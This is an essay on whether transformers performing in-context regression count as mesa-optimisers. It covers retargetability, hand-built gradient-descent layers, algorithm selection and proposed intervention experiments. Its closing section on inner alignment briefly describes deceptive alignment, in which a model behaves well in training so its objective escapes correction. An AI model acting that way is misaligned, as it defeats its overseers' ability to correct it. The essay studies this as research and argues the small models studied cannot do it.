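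Nostalgebraist requires an optimiser to be retargetable, meaning that its objective can change while its search procedure stays the same. Without this requirement, on this view, any program optimises something, since one can always pick a function that is highest when the program does whatever it does. Hubinger and colleagues discuss the same problem using the term "behavioural objective", the objective that a system appears to pursue from the outside. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective in this sense, which is to behave like a bottle cap. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) derives the objective implied by treating a classifier as if it optimised its predictions given the class probabilities, but does not claim that the classifier is a mesa-optimiser.

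Chan agreed that it makes sense to think of an optimiser as a retargetable search, but asked where the boundary lies. Would a circuit count as an optimiser if it descended the absolute, squared or largest error depending on the prompt? What if no prompt could switch the loss, but changing a parameter inside the network could? And how much of the circuit can one change before it becomes a new circuit? Chan suggested there may be no clear cutoff, as with other terms in the field such as "agent".

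The three losses in Chan's example can each have a different best weight. If a prompt shows the input 1 three times, with labels 2, 2 and 8, the best weight is 4 for squared error (the mean), 2 for absolute error (the median) and 5 for the largest error (the midpoint).

Linear attention can't switch between these losses. A gradient step on the absolute error requires the sign of each demonstration's error, but a linear attention layer can only multiply token entries and add up the products. So nostalgebraist's claim holds for this architecture with any weights.

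Other kinds of attention allow more. In the construction of *Transformers as Statisticians*, every token carries a copy of the implicit model's weights $w$, and attention uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, instead of the softmax. One layer changes the weights by

$$-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i \ell'(w^\top x_i,\, y_i)\; x_i$$

where $\ell'$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction. Each head contributes one ReLU term to $\ell'$. With $e = w^\top x_i - y_i$, the squared error needs two terms:

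$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(e) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-e)$$

The Huber loss, which treats small errors like squared error and large ones like absolute error, needs $e$ cut off at −1 and 1:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(e+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(e-1) - 1$$

Given enough layers, replacing the first set of heads with the second would change the answer for the labels 2, 2 and 8 from 4 to 2.5. The rest of the procedure, including the stored weights and the learning rate, would stay the same. This is close to Chan's case of a change inside the network, although it requires changing several heads rather than one parameter. Whether in-context gradient descent is retargetable therefore depends on its layout in the network. *Transformers as Statisticians* proves that such layouts exist for many convex losses, but not that training finds them.

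There is also a question about the word "explicitly". The hand-built gradient step never computes the squared error. It computes each demonstration's error and goes straight to the update, as ordinary optimisation code can also do. For example, the single line

$$y \leftarrow y\,(1.5 - x y^2/2)$$

is a step of Newton's method for finding $1/\sqrt{x}$. With $x = 4$ and a start of 0.3, it gives 0.396, 0.470 and 0.497, approaching 0.5, and no objective appears anywhere in it. Discussing this example, one forum commenter suggested a looser condition, that a reader can deduce the objective from the mechanism without simulating the whole run. The hand-built layer meets this condition because its value matrix contains the error term. The bottle cap's objective does not.

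Even a proven equivalence with gradient descent may leave the objective unclear. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models* (2025) proves that a transformer's forward pass is equivalent to preconditioned gradient descent on a multi-objective function, but this function is indexed separately for each layer, so the theorem does not give one objective for the whole pass.

### Choosing a procedure to suit the prompt

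Nostalgebraist added that if real transformers infer the objective from the context, a result about one built-in loss cannot explain how they do it. *Transformers as Statisticians* studies an intermediate case, constructing two mechanisms by which a transformer can use the context to choose among several built-in procedures.

In one of them, validation, the transformer splits the demonstrations into two parts, runs several learning procedures on the first part, and measures each procedure's error on the second. Three layers are then enough to output one of the procedures with nearly the lowest error, or an average of them.

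Suppose the first part contains only the demonstration 1 → 2, and the procedures are ridge regression with penalties of 0 and 1, which produce weights of 2 and 1. If the second part shows the input 1 with labels 1, 1 and 4, the squared errors total 6 for the weight 2 and 9 for the weight 1, so the transformer chooses the weight 2. With absolute error, the totals would be 4 and 3, so it would choose the weight 1.

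The other mechanism tests the data without using a loss. A single attention layer with six heads checks whether every label is 0 or 1. If so, the transformer uses logistic regression; otherwise, it uses least squares.

In experiments, a single transformer trained on prompts with noise levels of 0.1 and 0.5 came close to the Bayes-optimal error on both. Neither ridge regression with one fixed penalty nor transformers trained on only one of the levels could do this. Another transformer matched least squares on regression prompts and logistic regression on classification prompts. The researchers infer that these models must select an algorithm to some extent, but they did not examine the models' internal workings, which they list as an open question.

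Vladymyrov and colleagues found that a transformer can handle unknown noise without choosing from a list. They trained linear transformers with one to seven layers on prompts with 20 demonstrations and 10 inputs. In the simplest version, four numbers describe each layer. Two of them produce the gradient step and the input transformation of GD++. A third, $\omega$, rescales every label:

$$y_i \leftarrow \Big(1 + \omega \sum_j y_j^2\Big)\, y_i$$

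When $\omega$ is negative, noisier prompts lead to smaller answers, as in ridge regression. The fourth number reduces the effective gradient step as noise increases. The model adjusts its answer continuously and needs no component to determine which noise level applies.

With five or more layers, these models matched or beat a version of ridge regression that first estimated the noise and had two extra settings tuned to the problem. Models restricted to GD++ did only about as well as ridge regression with a fixed penalty.

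The rescaling step is also relevant to the forum dispute. After the first layer, each $y_j$ holds the rescaled label minus the implicit model's prediction, so $\sum_j y_j^2$ is the implicit model's squared error on the context, measured against the rescaled labels. Unlike the hand-built gradient step, this network computes the value of a loss, but it uses that value to estimate how noisy the prompt is, not to compare candidate answers.

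*Selective Induction Heads* (2025) describes a clearer case of comparison. Each token in its sequences depends on the token a fixed number of positions back, and this distance varies between sequences. The paper constructs a transformer that scores each possible distance by how probable it makes the transitions seen so far, then copies from the distance with the highest score. Its attention patterns resemble those of trained transformers.

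Whether a model that selects among built-in procedures represents an objective depends on how it selects. If it only checks whether the labels are 0 or 1, it does not represent one, because the check doesn't measure how good any answer is. If it uses validation, it computes a score for every candidate and the scores determine the output, which meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition better than gradient descent does. The search covers only a handful of candidates, but the definition sets no minimum. One could also replace the validation loss without changing the candidates, as in the example with the labels 1, 1 and 4.

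Even so, the weights fix the loss used for validation, so the prompt can affect which procedure is selected but not the criterion for selecting it. Because nobody has shown that the trained models use validation, their ability to adapt to the prompt is not evidence that they represent an objective.

### Different objectives, same answers

The cleanest result in this literature, the match between a one-layer model and one gradient step from zero, does not identify the loss being minimised. If the labels are +1 and −1, the first step is a multiple of $\sum_i y_i x_i$ for squared error, for the logistic loss used in classification, and for the loss $-y\,w^\top x$, which rewards predictions with the right sign. These steps differ only in scale, which the learning rate can absorb.

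The three losses give different weights after a second step of gradient descent. With a single demonstration, 1 → 1, and each learning rate chosen so that the first step raises the weight from 0 to 0.5, the second step raises it to 0.75 for squared error, 0.88 for logistic loss and 1 for the third loss. Von Oswald and colleagues found that their one-layer model also behaved like gradient descent on squared error when they applied it repeatedly, which is better evidence about the loss than the single step.

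The loss on the query can be equally hard to identify. Training on squared error favours the mean of the posterior, while training on absolute error favours the median. The two are equal when the weights and noise are Gaussian, but they differ if, for example, the prompt leaves a 60% chance that the weight is 0 and a 40% chance that it is 3. For the query 1, the mean is 1.2 and the median is 0.

Two algorithms can also agree on every noise level in training and disagree elsewhere. Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that two layers are enough to match the optimal ridge regression in very long prompts if the noise variance has only two possible values. In their set-up, ridge regression multiplies an initial estimate by $1/(1+\sigma^2)$, whereas the two-layer model multiplies it by a factor that changes linearly with $\sigma^2$. For variances of 1 and 3, the right factors are 1/2 and 1/4, and the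 line through them is

$$\frac58 - \frac{\sigma^2}{8}$$

At a variance of 9, ridge regression would use a factor of 0.1, but the line gives −0.5, so the model's answer has the wrong sign. The model looks like ridge regression in training, but it has only learned a line that matches ridge regression at two points.

The result in their experiments was milder. When the noise level was always 1 or 3, models with full weight matrices had lower errors than models with diagonal matrices on those levels, but higher errors on levels they had not seen. When the noise varied continuously, the two kinds of model performed about equally well, though the researchers still believed they were not identical.

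*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) gives an example outside regression. A model has to predict what follows the second appearance of a trigger token. If that appearance is always at the same position in training, the model can find the answer by position or by looking for whatever followed the trigger the first time. After one step of training, the attention weights contain both mechanisms, and their relative strength determines which one the model uses. Moving the trigger in a test sequence would show which one that is.

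### Experiments that could tell them apart

The simplest intervention is to change the noise. *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels* (2024) sets the training and test noise separately, and measures error against the noise-free answer to the query. Suppose a model trains with a noise variance of 1 and then receives 20 demonstrations with a variance of 9. If it uses a fixed penalty, it should still multiply the least-squares weights by about 0.95. If it estimates the noise from the prompt, this factor should drop towards 0.69. If it only fits the context, the factor should be 1 at both noise levels.

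Changing the shape of the noise can also help identify the objective. A few labels with very large errors would pull a squared-error fit towards them but hardly affect an absolute-error fit. This test and the previous one identify the rule that the answers follow, but they can't show whether the network contains a loss.

To test whether a model represents its objective, researchers would have to edit the suspected loss inside the network. In a model like those of Vladymyrov and colleagues, they could take the value of $\sum_j y_j^2$ from a noisy prompt and insert it while the model processes a clean one. If the model uses this value to estimate noise, its predictions should shrink as if the clean prompt were noisy. In a model with separate heads for the derivative of the loss, replacing those heads should move the prediction from the mean of the labels towards their median.

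The edited quantity could also be a belief. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) studies whether small transformers track the log-odds of a hidden cause, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, as evidence arrives. A model can update this number without using a loss function. In the earlier example with a 60% chance of 0 and a 40% chance of 3, editing the belief would change these percentages, while editing the loss would leave them unchanged and move the answer from 1.2 to 0.

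Any edit can disturb a network, so these experiments need controls. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies the same interventions to three language models from different developers. It counts a causal link as replicated if the effect has the same sign in each model and clearly differs from zero, while a matched control has no effect beyond noise. Where no single attention head is necessary, the control is a random direction of the same size. The criterion allows the strength of the effects to vary between models, and it varied by up to a factor of three. Edits to a suspected representation of the loss should meet a similar standard.

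### Consequences for inner alignment

Hubinger and colleagues call the gap between a mesa-optimiser's objective and the training objective the inner alignment problem. The gap between the training objective and what the programmers wanted is the outer alignment problem. The small models show that ordinary training can produce a procedure that lowers a loss nobody programmed in. This supports part of the concern, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explicitly extends to next-word prediction.

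The known failures of these models are less worrying than the ones Hubinger and colleagues fear, in which a model keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong objective, like the maze agent that finds red objects instead of doors. When a one-layer regression model overshoots on unusually large inputs, its error rises on the demonstrations as well as the query, so it has lost the ability to reach its objective rather than switched to another one. A model that fits mislabelled demonstrations very well when its user wanted the true answer would be a closer analogue.

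*Take Goodhart Seriously* notes that "inner misalignment" is sometimes used more broadly, to mean any difference between the ideal solution and the trained one. In that sense, an image classifier that makes mistakes is misaligned even if it has no inner objective, and evidence of in-context gradient descent adds nothing to the case that a model is misaligned.

None of this is a reason to expect these transformers to seek power. One participant in the forum discussion argued that an optimiser has reason to seek power only if its objective depends on the real-world consequences of its outputs. Squared error on a list of demonstrations does not depend on them, so money or influence would not lower it. The commenter who had defended davidad's use of the term agreed that these transformers don't seek power, but objected to making power-seeking part of the definition. Gradient descent on a network's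 weights is plainly an optimiser, and it doesn't seek power either. On this view, the results matter mainly to people who had thought that neural networks could not implement an optimiser.

In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well in training so that training will not change its objective. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists*, the model would need to have an objective of its own and understand that it is in training. A model can fit a line to twenty points without meeting either condition.

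But finding no inner loss would not show that a language model is safe. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. A language model can also compare several courses of action in a long chain of thought, where each forward pass uses the text that earlier passes produced. It could pursue a goal about the world across thousands of passes, even if no single pass contained anything like gradient descent.
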